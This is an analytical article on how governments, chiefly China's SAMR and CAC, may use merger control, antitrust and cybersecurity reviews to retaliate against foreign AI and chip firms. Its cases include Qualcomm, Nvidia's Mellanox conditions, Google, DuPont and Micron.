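# Competition and security reviews used as retaliation against foreign AI companies

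## What a retaliatory review is and how one can be recognised

A retaliatory review is a legally authorised investigation of a foreign company that a government opens, times or settles in order to respond to or pressure the company's home government. The investigation may concern competition, product security, the handling of personal data or the purchase of a local firm. Governments also have ordinary reasons to investigate these matters, and they investigate their own companies on the same grounds. Since 2018, when the United States and China began raising tariffs on each other's goods, critics have repeatedly accused governments of using reviews to retaliate, often in cases against companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) or make the chips it runs on.

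Retaliation can also be open. Article 40 of the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Foreign Investment* (2019) allows China to take measures against any country that discriminates against Chinese investment. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry vowed to respond if Washington enforced new curbs on remote access to AI chips. In a retaliatory review, by contrast, the government does not admit to retaliating. The closest established concept is the informal sanction. *Informal economic sanctions* (Lim and Ferguson, 2022), a study of China's pressure on South Korea over the American THAAD missile-defence system, defines it as disruption of commerce that a government directs without putting it into law or acknowledging it as coercion. A retaliatory review is also unacknowledged,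 but it has a basis in law.

Hiding the motive can make retaliation harder to challenge. *Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese sanctions based on Chinese-language sources, attributes their vagueness to a wish for plausible deniability, which helps a government evade institutional constraints. An article on Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, similarly argues that when Chinese officials cite pests as the reason for banning farm imports, the targeted country finds it harder to take legal action. According to Medeiros and Polk (2025), China has been building new legal and regulatory tools since 2018 to impose costs on particular companies and countries.

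Chinese officials make the reverse charge. In July 2026, US officials threatened to investigate Chinese AI firms for "distilling" American models, that is, training on their outputs. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing Washington of politicising technology and trade under groundless pretexts, according to the state-media report *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (Global Times, 2026). *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (Hu and Liu, 2026), in the same newspaper, describes US investment screening as part of an effort to hold back Chinese technology. That motive would be containment, which differs from retaliation because it does not require a provocation.

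### Opened, timed or settled

People arguing about a suspicious case tend to treat three questions as one: whether the government had political reasons for opening it, for its timing, and for settling or dropping it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority, announced an investigation of Google in February 2025, when President Trump imposed new tariffs. It reportedly halted the investigation in mid-September, while the two governments were negotiating over the American business of the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Both dates suggest that the investigation was tied to the trade dispute. Yet The Economist's *China aims antitrust law at US* judged that the main target was probably Android, Google's operating system, which runs on about 70% of Chinese smartphones and which Chinese planners would like to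 replace with a domestic one. If so, the authorities had an industrial-policy motive that predated the tariffs. Android's market share could also explain the investigation on ordinary competition grounds, because Article 24 of the National People's Congress's *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) lets the authority presume that a company with half of a market is dominant.

A case can therefore be political even when the violation is real. A police officer who stops only the cars of a rival's supporters may find that every one of them was speeding. In October 2025, one day after China announced new export controls on rare earths, SAMR opened an investigation of Qualcomm, the American chip designer, for failing to report a takeover. Qualcomm acknowledged that it had not reported the deal. That settles the legal question, but it doesn't explain why SAMR opened the investigation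 that week.

### The four instruments

Antitrust law covers two kinds of case. In a conduct case, a competition authority investigates a company for colluding with rivals or abusing a dominant position. In merger control, it reviews takeovers, normally before they close. SAMR handles both in China. In the United States, by contrast, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission generally have to persuade a judge before they can stop a merger.

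SAMR can review a takeover even if neither the buyer nor the target is Chinese. The Anti-Monopoly Law applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in China, and SAMR can demand a filing for a takeover below the usual size threshold if there is evidence that it may harm competition. Once the filing is complete, SAMR has 30 days for a preliminary review, 90 for a full review and up to 60 more for an extension, a maximum of 180 days. If it misses the deadline, the companies may go ahead. But SAMR may pause the review period when documents are missing or a new fact needs checking, and according to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, an ordinary review takes six to nine months or more.

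Delay can block a merger as effectively as a veto, because merger contracts usually contain a date after which either side can withdraw. Intel dropped its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor in 2023 after the Chinese authorities had not approved it in time. The Chinese regulator, SAMR, must publish any prohibition and any merger conditions, which are promises a company makes in return for approval and which SAMR can enforce years later. If a deal lapses because of delay, there is no decision for SAMR to publish or for the companies to appeal.

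Abuse of dominance carries a fine of 1% to 10% of the previous year's turnover. Completing a takeover that harms competition carries a fine of up to 10%, and SAMR must order the companies to undo the deal. SAMR may multiply fines by two to five in extremely serious cases, so the theoretical maximum is 50% of one year's turnover. A company that unlawfully completes a takeover that does not harm competition risks a fine of at most 5 million yuan, well under a million dollars. Companies can challenge any of these decisions in court, but they must first request administrative reconsideration of merger rulings.

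China uses cybersecurity review to decide whether technology products bought by important operators endanger national security. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the reviews with twelve other bodies, including the ministries of state security and commerce. The *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (English text in Creemers and Webster, 2022) require operators of critical infrastructure to report purchases that could affect national security, and online platforms with data on more than a million users to report before listing abroad. Any member body can also propose a review on its own initiative, but a central Party commission must approve it.

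This instrument is especially hard to judge because reviewers must weigh the risk that "political, diplomatic, and trade factors" will stop supply. If Washington restricts chip exports, American suppliers become riskier under this criterion, so a review that follows may be both a response to the restriction and a correct application of the rules. The rules do not require the result to be published and have no article on appeal. The Chinese buyer is the formal party and receives the written conclusion. The foreign supplier must cooperate and may complain of bias to the review office or another relevant department. The supplier's main loss comes from customers who may no longer buy from it.

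A data-protection action is an order or fine by a privacy regulator over how a company collects, stores or transfers personal data. In the European Union, national authorities apply the General Data Protection Regulation, including to companies based elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. They can open a case after a complaint or on their own initiative. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but an order to stop processing local users' data may do more harm to a young company, since it can shut the company out of the market within days. Companies have a right to challenge binding decisions in court, and authorities usually publish the important ones.

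Investment review is a government's power to block or reverse a foreign takeover on national-security grounds. China's review office sits in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, which runs it jointly with the commerce ministry. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), a law-firm guide, still describes the NDRC's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020) as the governing rules. They require foreign investors to declare a deal in advance if it bears on national security and gives them control of a Chinese firm in a field such as important information technology or "key technologies". Control can mean half the shares, or less if the investor has major influence over management or technology. The three stages of a review last 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the last can be extended. The office can forbid a deal,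 attach conditions or, if the deal has already gone through, order the investor to sell and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

The office has no duty to publish its reasons. The Foreign Investment Law makes security decisions final. NPC Observer's *Summary of China's New Foreign Investment Law* interprets this as ruling out both reconsideration and court review. The United States also limits court review. An interagency committee chaired by the Treasury examines foreign takeovers, the president can block or unwind them, and the statute shields the president's decision from the courts. But in 2014 a federal appeals court allowed a Chinese-owned company to challenge the fairness of the process.

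### Why AI companies and chipmakers are exposed

AI developers can face all four instruments. They offer much the same product in many countries, so a regulator can reduce their revenue by closing one market, without acting against any factories. Their chatbots collect whatever users type, so they fall under privacy regulators from launch. Developers also buy smaller firms, and sometimes sell themselves, in deals that may need approval from several governments.

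AI companies also depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, so chipmakers belong in this account. Much of the dispute between the United States and China over AI concerns who may buy those chips. Chinese regulators can respond to American export controls by investigating the same companies that lose Chinese sales because of them. Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out the critics' case in *How China's Antitrust Tactics Undermine U.S. Tech Leadership*, written around the turn of 2025. She argues that China has turned to its competition authorities because its dependence on American chip technology limits its other ways of retaliating. She contrasts China's system with an American one untouched by politics, which is too generous to the United States, and her paper covers only antitrust, not investment screening or export controls.

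*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the wider pattern its name. It observes that networks of money, goods and information tend to grow around a few hubs. States with authority over the hubs can use them to watch others (the panopticon effect) or to cut others off (the chokepoint effect). American controls on advanced chips fit the chokepoint idea well. Chinese reviews fit it loosely, since their force comes mostly from the size of the Chinese market, and the paper distinguishes its theory from explanations based on market size. The theory also holds that states need suitable domestic institutions before they can exploit a network. That point still applies to reviews, because a statute that lets an agency demand documents, stop a deal or exclude a product is such an institution. An international system of AI safety audits could become another hub.

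### Six signs

Governments seldom confess to a retaliatory review, so outsiders have to infer one. Six signs help, and they bear on different questions.

The first sign people notice is that a review begins soon after a dispute. SAMR, for example, announced an investigation of the chemicals firm DuPont soon after a new phase of the trade war began in April 2025. Such timing is evidence about when officials chose to act, but it is weak evidence about whether they had a case. It also means less when disputes are frequent, because if two governments quarrel every month, almost any investigation will follow a quarrel.

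The reasons an authority gives for a review can also help show whether it is retaliatory. If the authority names the provision, the conduct and the evidence, outsiders can check its claim against the law. Silence should raise some suspicion, but less than critics often suppose, because competition authorities everywhere disclose little early in a case and a security agency may have real secrets to protect. Full reasons don't prove good faith either, since a careful official can write a convincing pretext.

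A third sign is a poor fit between the remedy and the alleged harm. When the American optics manufacturer II-VI bought the laser supplier Coherent in 2022, Chinese regulators required the companies to keep supplying Chinese customers, keep buying components from Chinese suppliers and cap prices in China. Scanlon reads all three conditions as protection for Chinese industry, but the supply and price conditions seem to fit ordinary competition concerns. A merged firm may well raise prices or cut off customers, and competition authorities exist partly to prevent this. The promise to keep buying from Chinese suppliers is harder to connect with harm to buyers. Even so, a poor fit suggests favouritism towards domestic firms more directly than it suggests retaliation against the United States.

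Comparing an authority's treatment of different companies can help distinguish protectionism from retaliation. Protectionism is more likely if the authority is lenient with domestic firms and equally hard on all foreign ones, while retaliation is more likely if it singles out firms from one country during a dispute with that country. SAMR's 2021 crackdown on Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, is evidence that it does not reserve antitrust law for foreign companies. However, it is hard to find companies that did the same thing. Scanlon notes that Chinese regulators eventually cleared the purchase of Toshiba's memory-chip business by Bain Capital, an American investment firm, in 2018. She suggests that they wanted to avoid antagonising Japan, which is possible, but one deal is not enough to establish that motive.

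Among the ways a case can end, withdrawal as part of a trade deal is the best evidence of retaliation. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to terminate its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including the antitrust ones, in a deal that Trump and President Xi Jinping reached in South Korea at the end of October 2025. Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, SAMR can suspend a conduct investigation if the company promises specific corrections, and it then checks that the company has kept its word. A case dropped in a trade deal bypasses this procedure. This still does not show that officials opened the case as a bargaining chip, because a government may give up a sound case for something it wants more. The United States also made a concession of this kind in the same deal, suspending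 for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which it had adopted on national-security grounds.

Finally, a working appeal lets someone outside the government test the case. It requires judges who can see the evidence, annul the decision and expect the agency to obey, and a statutory right to appeal does not guarantee that. Article 4 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law places enforcement under the leadership of the Communist Party, which gives a foreign company reason to doubt its chances against SAMR. A company may also decline to sue because it hopes to keep selling in the country, so the absence of a lawsuit is not an admission of wrongdoing. A court that upholds a fine has usually decided only that the agency had the legal power and the facts to impose it, and may never have considered why the agency chose that company or acted when it did.

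## Qualcomm and Nvidia: Chinese merger control and the US trade dispute

Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones and cars, has faced three serious Chinese competition cases since 2013. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train their models, has faced one, which SAMR opened in December 2024 and has not publicly closed. Three of these four cases concern takeovers in which neither company was Chinese.

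### How China can rule on a takeover between foreign companies

A foreign takeover needs Chinese approval if the companies sell enough in China. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the thresholds and last raised them in January 2024. Companies must now notify SAMR if at least two of them each sell more than 800 million yuan (about $110 million) a year in China and together they sell more than 12 billion yuan worldwide or 4 billion in China. In 2019, when Nvidia agreed to buy the Israeli networking company Mellanox, the threshold for each company's Chinese sales was only 400 million yuan. Mellanox sold $372 million (roughly 2.6 billion yuan) of equipment in China that year, according to Globes' *To buy Mellanox, Nvidia made covert China deal* (2026). China therefore had an ordinary legal basis for reviewing the deal. The companies also needed approval in the United States, Mexico, the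 European Union and Israel.

SAMR has power over foreign deals because buyers want to keep their business in China, even though it can't stop an American company from signing a contract in Israel. That leverage can make very large companies wait. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, visited China to lobby for the purchase of Tower Semiconductor (Fortune, 2024), but Intel still had to give up the deal.

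SAMR approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox almost a year after the companies first notified it, despite a statutory limit of 180 days for a review. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), the companies notified the deal on 21 April 2019, but SAMR did not accept the filing, which starts the clock, until 15 August. The companies withdrew it on 9 February 2020, 178 days later. SAMR accepted a new filing after three days and approved the deal on 16 April, 362 days after the first notification. The withdrawal was formally the companies' choice, but they had good reason to let SAMR start again, because a prohibition would have ended the deal and their contract gave them only until 10 June to complete it.

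SAMR sets how long merger conditions last and can investigate at any time whether the buyer has kept them. JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025) traces this power to the Anti-Monopoly Law. A buyer therefore remains exposed to changes in US-China relations long after it has combined the two businesses.

### Qualcomm's three cases

The first Qualcomm case concerned its patent licensing, not a takeover. In February 2015, after a 14-month investigation, the NDRC, the planning agency that then also policed pricing, fined the company $975 million. Qualcomm earned about half of its revenue in China at the time. Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan and China, counts the fine among earlier uses of regulation to punish American technology companies. It cannot have been retaliation for tariffs, because the tariff dispute began three years later.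 The NDRC may have wanted to help Chinese phone makers, which paid many of the royalties in question. South Korea, an American ally, also fined Qualcomm over its patent licensing in 2016, but Korean officials had their own phone makers to consider.

China's conduct in the second case is much harder to defend. In 2016 Qualcomm agreed to buy NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars and connected devices, and its bid eventually reached $44 billion. Eight other jurisdictions, including the United States and the European Union, approved the deal, but China never did. In July 2018 Qualcomm let the deal lapse and paid NXP $2 billion in compensation. Scanlon reports in *How China's Antitrust Tactics Undermine U.S. Tech Leadership* that trade experts widely interpreted the delay as retaliation for the first Trump tariffs. SAMR, China's market regulator, said that it regretted Qualcomm's decision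 and that the company's proposals had not solved the competition problems.

Akin Gump put the length of the Chinese review at about 18 months, so it began well before the tariffs of 2018. The tariffs can't explain why the authorities started the review, but they may explain why it never finished. The best evidence for this came on 1 December 2018, when the White House announced, after a dinner between Presidents Trump and Xi in Buenos Aires, that Xi was open to approving the purchase if Qualcomm presented it again. Qualcomm declined. Any real competition problems that its proposals had left unsolved in July were still unsolved in December, but the two governments were now discussing a truce.

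The third case began with Qualcomm's attempt to buy Autotalks, a small Israeli firm whose chips let cars exchange signals with each other and with road equipment. Qualcomm offered $350 million in 2023. That deal collapsed in 2024 amid regulatory concerns, and Qualcomm returned in mid-2025 with a far lower offer, according to Tom's Hardware's *China probes Qualcomm with antitrust investigation* (2025). The Economist puts the deal at $80 million. It fell below China's merger-review thresholds, but SAMR had already stated that this purchase would need its approval. Qualcomm completed it in June 2025 without reporting it.

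SAMR described the investigation it announced on 10 October 2025 as routine, and Qualcomm's admission supports SAMR's legal case. The competition case is at least plausible, because Qualcomm is a leading supplier of connected-car technology and the US Federal Trade Commission had also investigated the first bid, although Tom's Hardware objects that the two companies work in entirely different industries.

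The timing seems less routine. SAMR announced its investigation four months after the deal closed, a day after the commerce ministry's rare-earth controls and on the same day that the transport ministry set new docking fees for American-owned ships. Three ministry-level bodies moved against American interests within two days, which suggests they coordinated. The stakes under competition law were probably small too, because the purchase was minor and fines are capped at 5 million yuan unless SAMR finds harm to competition. The government was preparing to meet Trump at the end of that month, so the announcement itself probably mattered more to it than any likely penalty.

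### What Nvidia promised in 2020

Nvidia announced its $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox in March 2019. Mellanox made the equipment that connects servers in a data centre so that thousands of processors can work on one task, and Nvidia made the processors, known as graphics processing units (GPUs). The companies did not compete with each other. SAMR objected that customers who needed Nvidia's GPUs might have to take Mellanox's network equipment as well, and that rival network suppliers would then lose their buyers.

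SAMR had figures to support this. According to Akin Gump, SAMR found that Nvidia held 90–95% of the world market for GPU accelerators and 95–100% of the Chinese market. Mellanox held 80–85% of the Chinese market for one kind of interconnection equipment and 65–70% of the Chinese market for high-speed Ethernet adapters. Any competition authority would closely examine a merger of two such companies. But SAMR is more willing than other major authorities to object to mergers between companies that do not compete, and the European Commission had approved the same deal without conditions in December 2019.

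SAMR attached seven conditions and published five. Nvidia promised to:

- keep supplying GPUs and network equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and let customers buy enough to stockpile for up to a year
- sell the two kinds of product separately
- keep its products working with those of other suppliers
- keep certain Mellanox communication software open source
- protect rival manufacturers' confidential information, in part by keeping the GPU and network teams apart

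Most of these address the worry about tying, but the stockpiling right is different. No earlier Chinese merger decision had contained one, and Akin Gump concluded in 2020 that SAMR wanted it partly in case Washington tightened export restrictions. It interpreted the open-source promise the same way. Chinese officials were therefore using merger control to protect Chinese customers from American policy more than two years before the main American controls on AI chips. This was industrial security policy rather than retaliation, because in April 2020 there was nothing yet to retaliate against. Politics may have helped Nvidia at this stage. The approval came sooner than many in the industry expected, and Akin Gump thought the most important reason was China's wish to appear as a responsible power that welcomes globalisation.

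SAMR's published decision blacked out the other two conditions, which neither it nor its predecessor had done before. In December 2026 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described one confidential term under oath to two committees of the US House of Representatives (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript*, 2026). The Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that Nvidia had agreed to keep critical technology out of the United States. Primack (2026), in *Nvidia's secret deal with China*, describes a narrower promise to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel rather than move them to the United States. Teter said that the promise had no bearing on export controls and that he did not understand why China wanted it.

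A promise about where engineers live has no obvious benefit for a Chinese buyer worried about tying. Chinese officials may have wanted to keep the work further from the reach of American law, although American export rules can also cover foreign-made goods. CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) seems to go too far in reporting that the agreement helped state-controlled companies get around American controls and buy thousands of chips. The promise to keep supplying China was one of the public conditions, and Mellanox had a large Chinese business before Nvidia bought it. According to the documents behind the CBS report, one company, in which a Chinese state fund holds most of the shares, linked roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips into a single cluster in May 2024. The documents give no purchase date, so the company may have bought the chips while the sale was still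 legal.

### Export controls and the investigation

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. The H100 was then the most powerful GPU on open sale for training AI. Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, and when Washington restricted those a year later, it designed another, the H20. *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure* (Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the Trump administration required licences even for the H20, and that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for the lost sales. It also reports that in July the administration agreed to grant the licences in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

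SAMR opened its investigation on 9 December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. Most commentators connected the two events. Fortune suggested that Beijing wanted a bargaining position before Trump returned to office in January, which is compatible with the first explanation.

If Nvidia's offence was to stop supplying its best chips, it had been doing so openly since October 2022. SAMR waited 26 months, then acted within a week of a new American measure that mostly concerned other products. Domino Theory also questions why China would pursue Nvidia for market power when American controls were already shrinking the company's Chinese business.

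SAMR's investigation of Nvidia had some justification. Nvidia's dominance of AI chips also worried competition authorities elsewhere, and the United States and France opened their own investigations of the company in 2024. SAMR also appears to have investigated seriously. *China rules that Nvidia violated its antitrust laws* quotes people with knowledge of the matter as saying that SAMR spent months interviewing the parties and gathering legal opinions.

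On 15 September 2025 SAMR announced its preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the Anti-Monopoly Law and the conditions of the Mellanox approval. The statement was one sentence long (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). SAMR set no penalty and said it would investigate further. It did not name the condition that Nvidia had broken or describe any evidence.

American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid that day to discuss tariffs and TikTok. Two days earlier, the Chinese commerce ministry had opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips and a separate investigation into American measures against China's chip industry. According to Digital Watch's *China's market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law*, the Financial Times reported that SAMR had delayed the Nvidia finding to gain leverage in the talks. Engadget's *China says NVIDIA's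 Mellanox acquisition violated antitrust law* also reported that SAMR had reached its conclusion several weeks before publishing it. These reports rest on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the timing of the talks. The choice of day was probably political, but SAMR must already have had a finding in order to delay it, so the timing tells us little about whether the finding was wrong.

### The compliance trap

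SAMR has never publicly explained what Nvidia did. Stan (2026), in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*, reports that Nvidia has said in filings that the findings concern its compliance with US export controls. According to the Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Nvidia's February 2026 annual filing, the preliminary findings treat the weaker chips that American rules require for China as a violation of the Mellanox terms. heise online's *China* cites a Bloomberg report that points to Nvidia's promise not to discriminate against Chinese customers.

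If so, Nvidia could not obey American law without breaking its commitments to China. From April 2020 it had to supply China on non-discriminatory terms, but from October 2022 American law forbade it to sell China chips that it sold elsewhere. Withholding those chips or substituting weaker ones exposed it to enforcement by SAMR. The 2020 decision also barred Nvidia until April 2026 from seeking the removal of any condition.

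SAMR can reasonably argue that none of this excuses Nvidia. The company accepted the conditions voluntarily to close a very profitable deal. It knew that export controls might tighten, since the stockpiling clause makes little sense otherwise. If a foreign government's order cancelled a merger condition, Washington could release any American company from its promises to China by issuing a rule.

Nvidia can argue that the stockpiling clause supports its own case. If both sides foresaw tighter controls, they also agreed on a remedy, which was to let customers buy a year's supply in advance. The published conditions do not suggest that Nvidia guaranteed deliveries that American law forbade. It is also unclear what harm SAMR was trying to repair by September 2025, since it was accusing Nvidia of not supplying customers whom other authorities were discouraging from buying. The Economist reported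 that the authorities had told Chinese technology companies to stop using Nvidia's AI chips and that customs officers were cracking down on imports of advanced chips. Kahn adds that Beijing had ordered publicly owned data centres to source more than half of their chips from domestic producers. China's internet regulator, the CAC, had summoned Nvidia that July over the security of the H20.

Nvidia seems to have the stronger position on fairness. Whether its position is also stronger in Chinese law depends on the exact wording of the conditions, two of which are still secret, and SAMR has not published any reasoning that a lawyer could answer. Nvidia hoped to keep its Chinese customers and had little to gain from a fight, and its public reply was mild. According to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, it told reporters that it complied with the law "in all respects" and would keep cooperating with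 agencies as they assessed the effect of export controls on competition.

Nvidia has since come under pressure from the American side too. In December 2026 it was accused in Congress over the terms it had accepted to satisfy SAMR in 2020. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected to the word "secret" at a public hearing and preferred the term "non-public agreement".

### How large a fine the law allowed

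Press accounts differ on the penalty. Kahn gives a range of 1% to 5% of the previous year's sales in China, while Calcalist gives 1% to 10% of revenue. The Anti-Monopoly Law has no range of 1% to 5%, and its range of 1% to 10% applies to cartels and abuse of a dominant position.

The law sets no separate penalty for breaking merger conditions. The closest fit is Article 58, on unlawful takeovers, which sets a 10% ceiling on fines and no minimum if the takeover has restricted competition or may do so. SAMR would have little trouble meeting that test, because it found in 2020 that the purchase was likely to restrict competition unless Nvidia accepted conditions. The multiplier for extremely serious cases could then raise the ceiling to 50%. A minimum of 1% would apply only if SAMR treated Nvidia's behaviour as an abuse of dominance instead.

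These penalties did not exist when Nvidia made its promises. Until August 2022, SAMR could fine a company at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for an unlawful takeover. The first American controls on Nvidia's chips came two months after the amended law took effect, so if Nvidia broke its promises by withholding those chips, the new, far higher limit would apply.

The law sets the maximum fine at 10% of the previous year's sales but doesn't specify whether sales outside China count. In practice, the Chinese authorities have counted sales within China. The NDRC based Qualcomm's 2015 fine on Chinese sales, at a rate of 8%. When SAMR fined Alibaba in 2021, it took 4% of the company's Chinese sales in 2019, the year before it opened the case. By the same method, a fine on Nvidia would be based on its Chinese sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024.

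| Nvidia's fiscal year | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Fine at 10% | Fivefold maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2023 | $5.8 billion | $0.58 billion | $2.9 billion |
| To January 2024 | $10.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $5.2 billion |
| To January 2025 | $17 billion | $1.7 billion | $8.5 billion |

The first row matches the estimate in Caixin's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025), but that estimate uses a year that ended almost two years before the investigation began. The second row is the better guide, and it gives a fine of about $410 million at Alibaba's rate of 4% or about $820 million at Qualcomm's 8%.

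These sums are small for Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, so a $1 billion fine would equal about one day's sales. The American licence requirement of April 2025 cost it more than five times as much. A fine based on a later year might be smaller still, because Nvidia now assumes no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China. SAMR's more serious powers are to order changes to Nvidia's business in China and to keep the case open while customers decide whether to rely on its products. Domino Theory argues that a Chinese company sees a probe like this more as a signal about national objectives than as a legal procedure, and will tend to act on it before any ruling.

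### Google, DuPont and the truce

SAMR started and stopped its cases against Google and DuPont in step with the trade negotiations. The Google case began at the time of the February tariffs and reportedly ended during the TikTok talks in September. SAMR opened the DuPont case in April and suspended it in late July, just before another round of trade talks. SAMR announced that suspension itself, while the press reported the end of the Google case.

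Competition investigations of large companies commonly take a year or more, and the 2015 Qualcomm case took 14 months. SAMR dropped the DuPont case after about three months and the Google case after about seven, without publishing a finding that either company had done nothing wrong or commitments that had resolved SAMR's concerns. The Google case reportedly ended at almost the same time as SAMR announced its finding against Nvidia, so during the Madrid talks the agency was easing pressure on one American company while increasing it on another, which would be useful in a negotiation. The pattern in the DuPont and Google cases is better evidence of retaliation than anything in the Nvidia case, where SAMR had an earlier decision to enforce.

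An investigation can have both an industrial and a diplomatic motive. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who wrote *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism*, told The Economist that SAMR's investigations often serve both as leverage in the trade war and as a way to secure China's supply chains.

The truce of autumn 2025 was also supposed to end the chip cases. In a statement on 1 November, the White House listed China's promise to drop them under the aim of ending "Chinese retaliation" against American chipmakers, but it did not name Nvidia or Qualcomm. Chinese officials have not accepted that label for SAMR's cases. China's commerce ministry described the result of the talks more vaguely, as a consensus on how to handle individual cases involving companies. On 4 November, the research firm Trivium China asked in *US says China will drop antitrust probes into US chip companies* (2025) whether China was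 really dropping the cases.

SAMR appears not to have formally closed its Nvidia case. In its annual filing in February 2026, Nvidia still warned investors of possible fines and business restrictions in China over the Mellanox findings. On 3 December 2026, Stan reported that SAMR had yet to publish its final conclusions. Nvidia became eligible in April 2026 to ask SAMR to lift the conditions on the Mellanox acquisition, but they remain in force until SAMR formally removes them. It is unclear whether SAMR ever formally closed the Qualcomm case.

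SAMR can keep an unfinished investigation open with very little effort and resume it without having to justify a new one. China promised to end its investigations permanently, but the United States suspended its rule on affiliates of restricted companies for only one year from 10 November 2025. If Chinese officials expected the American concessions to lapse, they had a reason to leave the Nvidia case open.

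In November 2026 Beijing warned Washington against new curbs on chips. Euronews' *China warns US over chip curbs* (2026) described the dispute as a threat to the meeting between Trump and Xi expected the following week. If Washington enforces the curbs, SAMR could return to the Mellanox finding, fine Nvidia, or refuse to lift the 2020 conditions, and it already has the legal authority for each.

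## Micron and Nvidia's H20 chip: Chinese cybersecurity reviews

SAMR could act against Nvidia because Nvidia had made promises to get an acquisition approved. The CAC, China's internet regulator, can review a technology product simply because important Chinese organisations use it. In 2023 it reviewed the products of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. In 2025 it questioned Nvidia about the H20, a weakened AI chip made for China, without opening a formal review.

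### How a review works

The CAC's authority rests on two broad laws. The National Security Law of 2015 provides for security reviews of internet technology, and the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, applies them to purchases by operators of "critical information infrastructure". According to DigiChina (2023), a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, interim detailed rules followed in 2017, final ones in 2020 and a revision that took effect in 2022. The CAC has sometimes acted ahead of these rules. In July 2021 it opened a review of the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, two days after Didi listed in New York. It then proposed the rule that requires large platforms to report foreign listings. The case ended with a fine of 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion).

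Critical information infrastructure means, roughly, the computer systems that essential services depend on. Rödl & Partner's *Implementation and Implication of Cybersecurity Review Measures* (2022) lists communications, information services, energy, transport, water, finance and public services among the sectors covered. Outsiders find it hard to tell which systems count, so a foreign supplier can't always know which of its customers a ban would cover.

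Whether an operator's report or the government itself started a review matters for judging its motive. Article 16 of the rules lets the government start one, and the law firms CMS and WilmerHale both interpret the article that way, though DigiChina found no explicit power to do so. An operator's report concerns one product bought for one setting, so the reviewers might reject a component for the electricity grid and accept it for a factory. A review that the government starts can cover everything a company sells.

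After an operator files its report, the review office has 10 working days to decide whether a review is necessary. It then has 30 working days for a preliminary review, or 45 in a complicated case. The other government bodies have 15 working days to comment on its proposed conclusion. If they all agree, the review ends. Otherwise, a special procedure begins, which should normally take no more than 90 working days but which the office can extend. The Communist Party's central cybersecurity commission must approve the result. The process can last about eight months even without an extension, not counting time spent gathering extra documents.

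The confidentiality rule protects companies' trade secrets and unpublished documents, but the text translated by Creemers and Webster does not give a supplier the right to learn why it failed. The penalties fall on the supplier's customers. According to Linklaters (2025), a critical operator that uses a product without clearance faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. Since January 2026 it must also "eliminate impacts on national security", which may mean replacing installed equipment.

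### Micron: a ruling without findings

On 31 March 2023 the CAC announced in a single sentence that it was reviewing the products Micron sold in China. The stated aims were to protect the supply chain of critical infrastructure, guard against hidden product problems and defend national security. WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* concluded that the CAC had probably started the review on its own initiative, and that it was probably the first of this kind against a foreign company. Micron said it was cooperating and stood by the security of its products.

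On Sunday 21 May, the CAC announced that it had found "relatively serious" cybersecurity risks that endangered the supply chain of critical infrastructure, and it told the operators of that infrastructure to stop buying from Micron (Fortune, *China says U.S. chipmaker Micron’s products pose ‘significant security risks’*, 2023). It did not describe the risks or name the products. The review had taken about 33 working days, barely longer than the time allowed for the preliminary stage alone. The government bodies involved probably agreed at once, or had done much of the work before the review was announced.

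Hackers seldom attack through memory chips, because the chips store data and normally run no code, according to AJOT, a trade journal that carried Bloomberg's report on the ruling. But Micron also sells solid-state drives, which run their own software. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a hacking group, widely linked to American intelligence, that could reprogram the built-in software of drives from more than a dozen brands. The CAC could have found something similar in Micron's drives. If it did, it could have named the product line without helping attackers much, and Chinese operators would have known which equipment to replace first.

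### Retaliation, supply risk and the Huawei comparison

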